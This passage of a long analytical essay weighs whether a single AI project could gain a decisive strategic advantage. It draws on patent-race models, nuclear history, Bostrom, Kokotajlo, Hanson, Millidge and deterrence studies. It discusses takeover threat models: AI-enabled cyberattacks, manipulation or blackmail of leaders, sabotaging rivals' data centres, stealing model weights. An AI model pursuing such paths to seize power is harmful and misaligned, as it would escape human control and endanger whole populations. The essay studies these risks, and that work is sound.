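In a 1983 model by Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole, experience accumulates, and the result is very different. Suppose company A needs ten more months to finish and company B needs eleven, each month costs each company $1 million, and the patent is worth $15 million. Either company would make a profit alone. But if both continue, A finishes first and B loses $10 million. If A can see what B is doing and match any attempt to speed up, B should quit today. A can then slow down because it no longer has a competitor. A one-month lead decides the contest, and in the pure version of the model a one-day lead would too.

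The follower stays in the race if it has some way to leapfrog the leader, which means overtaking before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and his co-authors identified two ways. The follower may be able to work in secret for a while, so that the leader learns of the danger too late. Or the project may have several stages, so that a lucky breakthrough in an early stage can put the follower in front. Both make the race closer and more expensive.

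Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1985 that the company nearer to the finish does not always win, because a trailing rival with lower costs or more to gain can make it drop out. In a 1987 paper, they added luck. The follower then often keeps going, but the leader tries harder than the follower, and both try hardest when they are close together.

Patent-race models fit the nuclear race badly. In a patent race, a follower should give up once its rival has won. The Soviet Union knew it was years behind, but Stalin set up a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The second country to build a bomb still gets most of what it needs from it, which is protection from the first. A follower has reason to quit only if finishing second is worth less than it costs.

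Stafford and Trager change the models so that competitors gain something from each small advance as well as from reaching the final milestone, and the leader can share some of its discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. When small advances are worth little, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the two avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader into a deal.

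### The conditions for a decisive lead

Four conditions seem to separate the cases in which coming first was decisive from those in which it wasn't:

1. There is a threshold effect. Below some level of performance or some number of users a competitor gets very little, and above it a great deal.
2. Imitation is slow, because of secrecy, difficulty or law.
3. The leader can use the prize before rivals arrive. A working device is not enough if the leader has only a dozen of them and cannot deliver them.
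4. The leader is willing to use it.

The atomic bomb met all four conditions against Japan in August 1945, but only the first two against the Soviet Union. The United States gained little from its four-year monopoly beyond some Soviet caution. The hydrogen bomb met even the first two conditions less well. Bell's telephone met all four, and VHS did too for as long as people watched tapes.

The faster a leader can act, the less time it needs before rivals catch up. The United States needed only four weeks with the atomic bomb to force the surrender of Japan, which was already close to defeat. Its four-year nuclear monopoly was not enough against the Soviet Union, which could have occupied Europe in response. Whether a lead of some months is decisive therefore depends on what the leader could do in that time and how its target could retaliate.

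Companies usually meet the fourth condition easily, because using the prize means selling the product. For governments, using it may mean killing millions of people. Truman's refusal depended a lot on who he and his advisers were, and Stalin might have decided differently with the same arsenal and the same four-year monopoly.

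## How could one AI project gain a lead that no rival can contest?

The United States got little out of its four-year nuclear monopoly, partly because it spent most of those years building enough bombs to matter. An AI project might need far less time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a lead of a few months could be enough to take over the world, if AI improved fast enough during those months. His argument runs roughly as follows:

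1. One project builds an AI that can do most of the work of improving itself.
2. The project's takeoff is short compared with its lead, so it finishes before the next project starts.
3. By then the gap in capability between the two is vast.
4. The leader turns its capability into power, for instance by inventing weapons or breaking into its opponents' computers, until it has a decisive strategic advantage.
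5. It uses this advantage to stop anyone else from following, and so creates a singleton.

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He defines the speed of progress as the effort put into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. After the crossover, every improvement to the AI increases the effort available for the next one. Bostrom also expected the difficulty to fall, and concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, wrote in *Superintelligence 6* that she didn't think this argument held. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it circular, because Bostrom's reasons for expecting a fast takeoff seem to work only if part of the takeoff is already fast. Nobody knows yet whether AI research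 can speed itself up this much, and even if it can, the later steps might still fail.

### What a lead of four months is worth

Suppose that AI capability doubles every d months, and that a rival follows the same path L months behind the leader. The leader's capability is then greater than the rival's by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Capability doubles every | Lead of 1 month | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 12 months |
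|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 1 week | about 20 | about 170,000 | over 4 quadrillion |

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. That would put it in a good market position but give it little basis for world conquest. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 170,000 times as capable.

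Like others, I find the bottom right-hand number unrealistic, because no technology doubles 52 times in a year and any takeoff will run into some limit. Suppose the limit comes after ten doublings, at one a week. The leader reaches it in ten weeks and is then 1,024 times as capable as a rival that hasn't started. The rival, four months behind, starts in week 17 and reaches the same limit in week 27, which closes the gap. The leader therefore has only a few months in which to act, so Bostrom's argument needs its last step, in which the leader stops the others.

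The formula also implicitly treats the lead as fixed, so a rival four months behind at today's pace would still be four months behind when everything moves much faster.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate even in a slow takeoff. He accepted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. Many people who expect a slow takeoff think it rules out domination by one project, because others will always be close behind.

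He first claimed that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years should be enough during the takeoff if progress becomes ten times faster, and about four months if it becomes a hundred times faster. Technology companies quite often have leads of that size.

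Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910, though he admitted that he was no historian. The claim is doubtful because Germany would have had to subdue about twenty times its own population.

Kokotajlo also had to explain how one project could pull ahead when the rest of the world does far more research. In his model, each project can use every public discovery plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most discoveries to work with, even if all the others together find many more. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, since the people and institutions involved would be much the same. He thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years without sales. He concluded that a slow takeoff had at least a 30% chance of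 giving one project, or one AI, the ability to take over the world.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is ten to a hundred times as fast as it was then, they equal only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his own 30-year standard only if progress were at least sixty times as fast.

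Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he described in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had measured the lead in secret discoveries, but his argument needed a lead in time. If a field makes 100 discoveries a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, its rivals need three years to catch up. If the field then speeds up to 1,000 discoveries a year, the same 300 secrets give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead.

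He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp to a motorway, three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If the leading project instead gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows a little, while the time between them shrinks greatly.

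The same thing can happen to the lead in Bostrom's argument. If capability doubles every four months, a leader that is four months ahead is twice as capable as its rival. If public research then makes both projects start doubling every week from the same day, the leader is still twice as capable, but its lead has dropped to one week. The factor of 170,000 appears only if each project speeds up when its own AI reaches the crossover, which gives the leader four months of rapid progress to itself. Grace noted in the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (2014) that most improvements before the crossover come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader may therefore reach the crossover with its rivals close behind.

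Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a lead tends to shrink by itself when research is spread over many projects. But he thought that a single company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought such an advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations. By then he was paying more attention to points of no return, after which people can no longer change course, and which may come well before anyone can conquer the world.

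### From capability to power

A project can be far better than its rivals at thinking and still be small. According to one estimate in the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even then it would have only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gain takes a little over 13 doublings. If productivity doubled every week, this would take about three months, but if it doubled every four months, it would take more than four years, giving everyone else plenty of time to respond. A project that started with $100 billion would need only about a 100-fold gain.

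Another participant objected that the project wouldn't have to outproduce everyone, since it could concentrate on the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with stealing theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, especially if they took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. In his review, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as saying that a major country could plausibly pull ahead and win a war easily, but that this is much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo answers that a company needn't fight its government if it can use lobbying and political campaigns, with AI's help, to take over from inside.

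People who expect a superintelligence to win easily often mention the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that likens a country holding the only superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. Kokotajlo doesn't think this undermines the comparison, because an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

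More recent wars suggest that much greater power doesn't guarantee success. Mateusz, a writer at the think tank Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and failed in all three. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Industrial countries could kill the islanders, but they can't make them cooperate without doing something morally unacceptable, though Mateusz admits that they also have little reason to try. He concludes that AI might make a country much more powerful without giving it a decisive advantage it could use in practice.

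These examples suggest that governing the world would be hard, but a singleton may not need to govern it. To protect its position, the leader only has to stop others from building comparable AI. It might do so by disabling their chip factories and data centres, which is much easier than governing a country like Afghanistan. The United States removed Saddam Hussein's government within weeks, but then failed to create the state it wanted in Iraq.

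### Theft and coalitions

Rivals don't have to repeat the leader's research if they can steal the result. A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief with enough chips can run a copy. Weights are more useful to a thief than the secrets Soviet spies took from the Manhattan Project, because the Soviet Union still needed four years after the theft to build a bomb.

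Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI companies can't currently keep determined governments out. On the five-level security scale they use, a company at level five can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and they probably couldn't reach four or five within a few months. A competitor can also copy part of a model's ability without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to paying customers.

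How much theft helps again depends on the pace of progress. If a thief needs a month to get a stolen model running, then at one doubling a week it is behind by a factor of about 20. It also needs the skill and computing power to continue developing the model. Still, a single theft erases most of the leader's lead. Strict security has drawbacks too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that intense surveillance may put off the best researchers, and that gathering a whole project in one secure place makes it easier to destroy.

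Followers could also pool their resources. If the leader has 30% of the world's AI chips and four rivals have 15% each, the rivals together have twice as many as the leader. In the Second World War, a coalition of this kind defeated Germany, which had been stronger than any of its neighbours. Kokotajlo doubts that pooling would be as easy in AI research, which he thinks depends on a few exceptional people talking face to face. The members would have to share their most valuable secrets with one another while keeping them from the leader. He adds that if they succeeded, the coalition would itself be a single project with a decisive advantage. This last point seems weaker to me than he suggests, because several governments that have to agree before they act are more like an alliance than a single ruler, and much easier for the rest of the world to live with.

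### Sabotage and preventive attack

A rival that can neither steal the model nor catch up may try to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman argue that this creates a dilemma for any American attempt to build superintelligence. Other countries will keep pace if their espionage works, and may attack if it doesn't, because they expect to be at America's mercy once the project succeeds. The United States could escape the dilemma only if its nuclear-armed rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the project had progressed, or believed they would win. Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy unlikely, since a project of this size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.

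They use the same reasoning against a slow takeover. If one country gradually pulls ahead, the others can see the result coming and interfere years in advance. Meanwhile, the technology will probably spread across borders, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to turn the threat of sabotage into a policy, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Each side would know that the other would disable any project that got close to superintelligence, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also lack reliable intelligence about each other's progress,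 and there is no obvious point at which an attack would be justified.

A government would also have to believe in the danger. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China would expect an American superintelligence to remove the Communist Party from power or end China's status as a great power. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss all this as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

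I doubt that rivals could depend on missiles to hold back the leader. If a takeoff lasted only a few weeks, a rival might learn of it too late. A takeoff of ten years would leave plenty of time to act, but the leader's latest improvement might never be worth a war. Covert sabotage is more plausible because a government can begin early and deny it, but it mostly just delays the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that better algorithms and chips will eventually let a project do without the enormous data centres that make the best targets.

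### Nuclear deterrence

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy its attacker's cities even after its army has been defeated. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe this threat of a second strike as central to how the United States and the Soviet Union avoided total war. Katzke and Futerman therefore set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability and undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If it met only the first condition, the leading country might have far stronger forces than China or Russia and still not dare to attack them.

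The political scientist James Fearon argues that the second condition will probably not hold, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a joint volume from Perry World House and RAND. He points to North Korea, which has 7% of America's population, a minuscule economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. The United States still can't safely invade it and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even enormous growth from AI wouldn't let a country conquer a nuclear power.

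To get around deterrence, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence against them. Some people, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, think AI could make this possible. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Submarines are the hardest targets because seawater blocks light and radar, so their pursuers have to rely on faint sounds and other weak traces that are easily lost in the noise of the ocean. An AI that combined readings from a huge number of sensors might be able to find them, and it might track mobile missile launchers on land in a similar way. It could also improve missile defence by telling warheads from decoys and guiding interceptors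 to the warheads.

Fearon replies that a first strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that nobody can rehearse it. If the target has 200 separate nuclear weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and on average two survive. At 99.9% each, the chance of complete success is 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of losing a city.

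The target can also make its weapons harder to find and destroy. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move its launchers at random, which even a superintelligence can't predict if the random choices are made in private. If the oceans become transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships can't follow. Against a perfect missile shield, a country might smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, is partly a response to existing American missile defences. It would be extremely dangerous for countries to hide bombs in each other's cities, and Fearon accepts that countermeasures carry risks.

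A single successful cyberattack might disable many weapons at once, so the calculation with 200 independent targets no longer applies. Fearon proposes cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes where they must communicate. He adds that a cyberattack would disable a command system only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But if an AI could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, he isn't sure what anyone could do, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

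Much depends on whether rivals have time to react. They can't build new submarines or launchers in the few weeks of a fast takeoff. But the leader also needs factories to build sensors and interceptors, and Fearon stresses that even brilliant designs must get through production and military organisations full of people who disagree. If takeoff is fast, the most plausible threats are therefore cyberattack and manipulation, which need the least new hardware. If takeoff is slow enough for the leader to build a missile shield, its rivals probably have time to find a way around it.

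Rendall and colleagues are less willing to rely on this. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Rendall and colleagues are right that a method can exist even if nobody has thought of it, but this is a reason for uncertainty and doesn't make a successful first strike likely. A government would also have to trust an untested plan with its own cities at stake, and Fearon doubts that many leaders would take the risk.

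Even if nuclear deterrence holds, it covers only the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and the few dozen that rely on an ally's. A leader in AI with much better conventional forces could threaten most of the others, and perhaps take territory that a nuclear power didn't consider vital. That could change many borders and governments. But there would still be at least one rival that the leader couldn't safely attack, and that rival could keep building its own AI.

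## What happens if many AIs grow in number gradually?

If the leading project can't stop the others, several AI powers will have to coexist. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this was always the more likely result. In late 2008 he debated the question with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small team might build an AI that could rewrite its own thinking and go from harmless to unstoppable in weeks or even hours. Hanson replied that hardly anything improves this way.

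Robin Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes excellent tools and uses them to make still better ones. On Yudkowsky's logic, the company should stop selling its tools, keep every improvement to itself and outgrow the world economy. Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California was something like UberTool. In the 1960s, it developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext to make people, including its own staff, better at solving problems. Its ideas ended up in everybody's computers, but the laboratory lost most of its staff and funding in the 1970s.

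Hanson argued that progress comes from many small innovations and that no single group makes more than a few of them, so a company that refuses to trade misses out on everyone else's. He also thought that outsiders had done better with each successive great acceleration in history. Other apes gained nothing from the rise of humans, but some foragers took up farming, and Britain's neighbours soon copied its factories.

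Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had helped with only a small part of the work and left the rest to unchanged human brains. For example, if filing and typing take up a tenth of a researcher's time, a perfect tool for both makes her only 11% faster. An AI that improved its own reasoning would improve the other nine-tenths. This answers the Engelbart example well, but it doesn't settle whether one project would keep the improvement to itself. Hanson expected AI projects that shared their work to beat secretive ones, while Yudkowsky doubted that AIs of different designs could use one another's parts.

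Hanson was closer to right about sharing. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and nearly every developer now uses some version of it. Hanson was less accurate about how AI would be built. He had praised Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand, but AI made its great advances with general learning methods.

### How big is the biggest innovation?

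Suppose there are a thousand discoveries to make in AI, and each improves an AI's ability by 1%. Seventy of them together double its ability, and a project that keeps three secret is about 3% ahead. If one discovery instead makes an AI a hundred times better, whoever makes it is far ahead until somebody else finds or steals it.

In later posts, Hanson based much of his argument on this unevenness, which he calls lumpiness. Part of his evidence is academic citations. In every field a few papers get far more citations than the rest, but relative to the field's average, the spread looks much the same across fields, including computer science. If citations are a rough guide to importance, a breakthrough far more important than all the others is no more likely in AI than in chemistry.

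It's an ingenious argument, but physics has the same pattern of citations, and physics produced the atomic bomb. A discovery can add modestly to what scientists know and still make a weapon possible.

Christiano similarly argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it to change the world a great deal. The better AI therefore arrives in an economy full of others that are nearly as good. By his test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is rather misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, faster than any large country has ever sustained. World output now takes more than twenty years to double.

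The standard counterexample to gradual growth is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of human ones, built on much the same plan, but far less than a third of human technology. Christiano replies that natural selection did not reward chimpanzees for being slightly better inventors, so the ability came late and quickly. Engineers have a reason to improve it all along, and would sell a mediocre artificial inventor as soon as they had one. That seems right, but a gradual takeoff could still leave one project dominant if it did a large enough part of the world's research, as Kokotajlo concluded after correcting his own argument.

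In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether AI has to be a single powerful agent. He described an economy of AI services, each of which does a particular job, such as translating a text or designing a chip, and stops when the job is done. Companies could automate AI research in the same way, with one service proposing designs, another testing them and a third looking for faults. AI would then improve AI, but the improvement would happen across a whole industry, and no single system would need its own goals or a plan for the world.

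Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, objected that general agents able to pursue long projects on their own would be more useful than Drexler's services. Events have mostly supported Ngo. Developers sell AI as a service, as Drexler expected, but they increasingly sell one general model that translates, programs and works alone for hours. However, several companies sell such models, so even though Drexler was wrong about specialisation, it doesn't follow that a single AI will dominate.

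### Counting AIs

Where many owners run AIs side by side, the strength of each depends a good deal on its AI population, the number of AI workers it can run at once:

AI population = total computing power / computing power one copy needs

A company with 100,000 chips that can each run 20 copies of an AI has two million AI workers. If it doubles its chips and its programmers halve the computing power each copy needs, it will have eight million.

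In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated how fast the AI population would grow. On the trends they used, the computing power for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, and AI uses it about ten times more efficiently each year. Together, these trends multiply the population by about 25 every year. At that rate, a million copies would become 15.6 billion in three years, nearly twice the number of people alive.

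That is an extrapolation, and the tenfold gain in efficiency is the less certain half. The gain applies to AI of a fixed ability, but developers often use such gains to run bigger and better models, each of which needs more computing power. And if one copy of an AI can't do a job, a billion copies may be no closer to doing it.

Suppose four owners hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the world's computing power. Together they can run ten million AI copies today, and their total computing power doubles every year. The computing power each copy needs stays the same.

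| Owner | Share | Copies today | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 4 million | 8 million | 128 million | 4.1 billion |
| B | 30% | 3 million | 6 million | 96 million | 3.1 billion |
| C | 20% | 2 million | 4 million | 64 million | 2.0 billion |
| D | 10% | 1 million | 2 million | 32 million | 1.0 billion |

A starts with three million more copies than D and ends with about three billion more, but A still has 40% of the total and D still has 10%. D also remains exactly two years behind. When everybody grows at the same rate, growth multiplies each holding and the total by the same number, so the shares can't change.

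The shares diverge only if one owner keeps growing faster than the rest. If A grows 2.2-fold a year while the others double, it has 63% after ten years and needs about 27 years to reach 90%. If A triples every year, it reaches 90% in less than six and a half years. If D triples instead, it overtakes A in about three and a half years, so starting first doesn't protect A from a faster rival. An owner might grow faster because it reinvests more of its income, pays less for electricity, or has a government that keeps chips from its competitors.

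A secret discovery may give only a temporary advantage. If A alone learns to run its AI on half the computing power, its share of the AI population rises from 40% to 57%, but returns to 40% once the others learn to do the same. A merger could matter more, since A and B together would immediately have 70%.

### What the owners compete for

In this scenario, an owner that releases a model a few months after its rivals loses some customers, and perhaps wins them back with the next model. Countries compete too, but they don't need to own the best AI to benefit from it. If Ding is right about earlier general-purpose technologies, a country that rents AI from abroad and uses it in every hospital and factory could do better than the country that invented it.

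Owners also have to bargain, and bargaining power doesn't follow size exactly. Suppose any group with more than half of the computing power can impose its terms on the rest. A can get there by joining with either B or C, so C, with 20%, is as useful an ally as B, with 30%. D makes a difference only when B and C need it to get past half without A.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks coalitions like these are the main reason a world of many AIs might last. In a 2026 essay, he contrasted "AI monotheism", in which one AI ends up controlling everything, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs of roughly similar power compete and cooperate. He draws on strategy games such as Civilization, where more land brings more cities, science and soldiers, which in turn bring more land. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents nearly always wins. But human opponents can foresee this and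 ally against the leader, and in Millidge's experience long games tend to settle into two evenly matched blocs.

Millidge expects AIs to behave more like the human players. A leader could avoid facing a coalition by gaining a decisive advantage before one formed. Its capability would have to double in much less time than its closest rival needed to reach its current level, and it would have to turn that capability into power before the rival also finished improving itself. Millidge doubts that a leader could manage this in a close race, partly because training a successor now takes three to six months. He leans weakly towards expecting a world of many AIs.

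Millidge also sees a safety advantage in such a world, because people can learn from a bad AI and build the next one better. A singleton's makers, by contrast, have to give it the right goals on the first attempt. He notes that researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to find a method for controlling GPT-4 without having seen anything like it. With many AIs, though, whatever stops a bad one from taking over also stops a good one from getting rid of the bad ones.

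In 2008, Hanson worried that treating a new technology as a total war, in which the first side to get it destroys the rest, might cause such a war among people who could have traded.

### Losing control without losing a war

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people might slowly lose control of their societies even if no AI ever attacks anyone. Governments and companies need people, which is partly why they serve them tolerably well today. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so it has a reason to educate people and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work and its owners pay most of the taxes, that reason weakens. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because their rulers often have less need to listen to their citizens.

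Every step on the way could look sensible, and no AI would have to disobey an order. A company replaces its managers with AI because a competitor has done so and cut its costs. A ministry lets AI draft its rules because AI drafts better ones. Kulveit and his co-authors stress that the changes reinforce one another: companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and people who get their news and companionship from AI may not object.

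People would still have votes and shares, and could tell their AIs to stop, but it is unclear whether this would protect a whole population that nobody needed. It is encouraging that democracies look after pensioners rather well, though most of them no longer work. But pensioners live among people whose work the state does need, and most of those people expect to be pensioners themselves one day. An owner who slowed down would also lose business to owners who didn't, even if its own AIs obeyed it perfectly.

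Competition could be hard on the AIs as well. Suppose a copy of an AI costs $1 an hour to run and its work sells for $10 an hour. Owners keep adding copies until AI labour is so plentiful that an hour of it sells for little more than $1. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson worked this out for emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of human brains. In his scenario, ems multiply until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, and humans, who can't compete at those wages, have to live on investments. *utopia in the fog*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes this future as broadly good on roughly utilitarian values if ems are conscious, though people without investments might disagree.

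Owners can copy AI software in minutes but need months or years to build data centres and power stations, so the copies soon use all the available computing power. After that, each copy earns only enough to cover its running costs. AIs that spend part of their income on anything else, such as looking after people, then grow more slowly than those that reinvest all of it. Millidge fears that this competition would erode good values even if every AI started with them. Governments could limit copying, but a country that did so alone would fall behind the others.

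A war between AIs might be worse for people than living in poverty among them. *the polarity problem draft*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how humans would fare among many superintelligences. People might survive if enough AIs were on their side, and they might have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do now. They might also become civilian casualties of a long and pointless conflict.

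If many AIs grow gradually, the outcome depends largely on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Millidge compares dangerous AIs to criminals, whom a mostly law-abiding society can keep in check, but the comparison works only if no single criminal can kill everybody. *would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* takes the pessimistic view that superintelligence would bring cheap weapons that nobody could reliably defend against. A central authority would then need the power to stop everyone else from building them, much as countries have bombed Iran's uranium enrichment plants. If that is right, people might have good reason to want a singleton, or at least a monopoly on the worst weapons, even if no AI project could seize one.

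### Would it last?

Many people expect a world of many AIs to turn into a singleton eventually. A commenter under Ngo's *distributed vs centralized agents* claims that a single central agent is stable and a multipolar world isn't, because any AI able to stop the others will do so before one of them overtakes it. The commenter's analogy, that no solar system has five suns, is wrong, since Castor is a system of six stars that orbit one another in pairs.

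A better argument is that a singleton may need to arise only once to end plurality, so even a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it. Plurality then has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. But this assumes that the risk stays the same. If it is 1% a year for the first ten years and halves every decade after that, plurality has roughly an 82% chance of lasting forever. The argument also assumes that a singleton never breaks up.

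Coalitions don't always save the weaker side. The historian Bret Devereaux describes in *Collections* (2023) how Rome's neighbours tried to limit its power and failed. In the Third Samnite War, from 298 to 290 BC, Rome beat a coalition of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls. The Greeks in Italy then brought in Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus, and lost as well. Once these coalitions had failed, it made more sense for everyone to side with Rome than to resist it. Millidge would presumably reply that ancient states could hardly communicate in time, while players in a game, or AIs, can coordinate at once.

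Ngo doubts that a singleton is the natural end point. He describes centralised agents as more efficient and distributed ones as more robust, meaning they keep working when something unexpected happens. He has also suggested that a single world order may seem inevitable partly because it is easier to imagine. His sympathisers point to sovereign states, and to plankton, whose many species compete for the same few resources without one taking over. Their opponents answer that the territory of the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648 and contains about seven now. But there are trends in both directions, since the United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because European empires broke up.

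Empires often break up because the people running them want different things, but a singleton made of AI copies might not have this problem. The computer engineer Wei Dai argues that AIs with exactly the same values would have no reason to lie to one another, so groups of copies might outcompete everybody else. Ngo doubts this, because a copy can't be certain that another copy still shares its values, and if it has any doubt it would rather keep resources than hand them over. How serious this problem is depends on how well AIs can inspect one another, which nobody knows yet.

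In a 1950 essay, the philosopher Bertrand Russell made a prediction much like the singleton argument. He wrote that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, by the end of the century human life would have ended, civilisation would have collapsed after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. None of the three had happened, as UnHerd noted in 2021. Russell had expected the quarrel between the Soviet Union and the West to lead to atomic war once the Soviets had enough bombs, but he underestimated how well governments would come to understand that neither side could win.

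One failed prediction isn't strong evidence, especially since fewer people would have survived to discuss it if the catastrophe Russell predicted had happened. His defenders also argue that the balance held because weapons stopped changing so fast. In 2000, hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody could reliably shoot down a large missile attack. If AI makes weapons change quickly again, fifty years of stability under the old ones may be weak evidence that a balance would last.

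How much people expect AI to change the world depends on what they think intelligence can do. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who describes a chasm between people who take superintelligence to imply near-omnipotence and people like himself who don't. Ngo guesses that the AI industry will accumulate power gradually, and that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does today. That would be an enormous change in a short time, but neither country's military lets it rule the world today.

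## Can a lead compound without an intelligence explosion?

When all the owners of AI grow at the same rate, their shares of the total stay the same, but if being bigger made an owner grow faster, its lead would compound. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that this could happen to countries once AGI exists, and that the leader might end up producing nearly all of the world's output. It could do so without attacking anyone and without any AI becoming superintelligent overnight.

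In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. Davidson expects AGI to end this steady rate, because a country could then turn its output into more workers by building chips and robots, which would produce more output to pay for still more of them. He had described a similar loop in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). For most of the last 10,000 years, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth sped up. Then richer families began to have fewer children, and income per head in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate for about 150 years. Davidson admits that most economists don't expect AGI to speed growth up much.

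He describes accelerating growth with this formula:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

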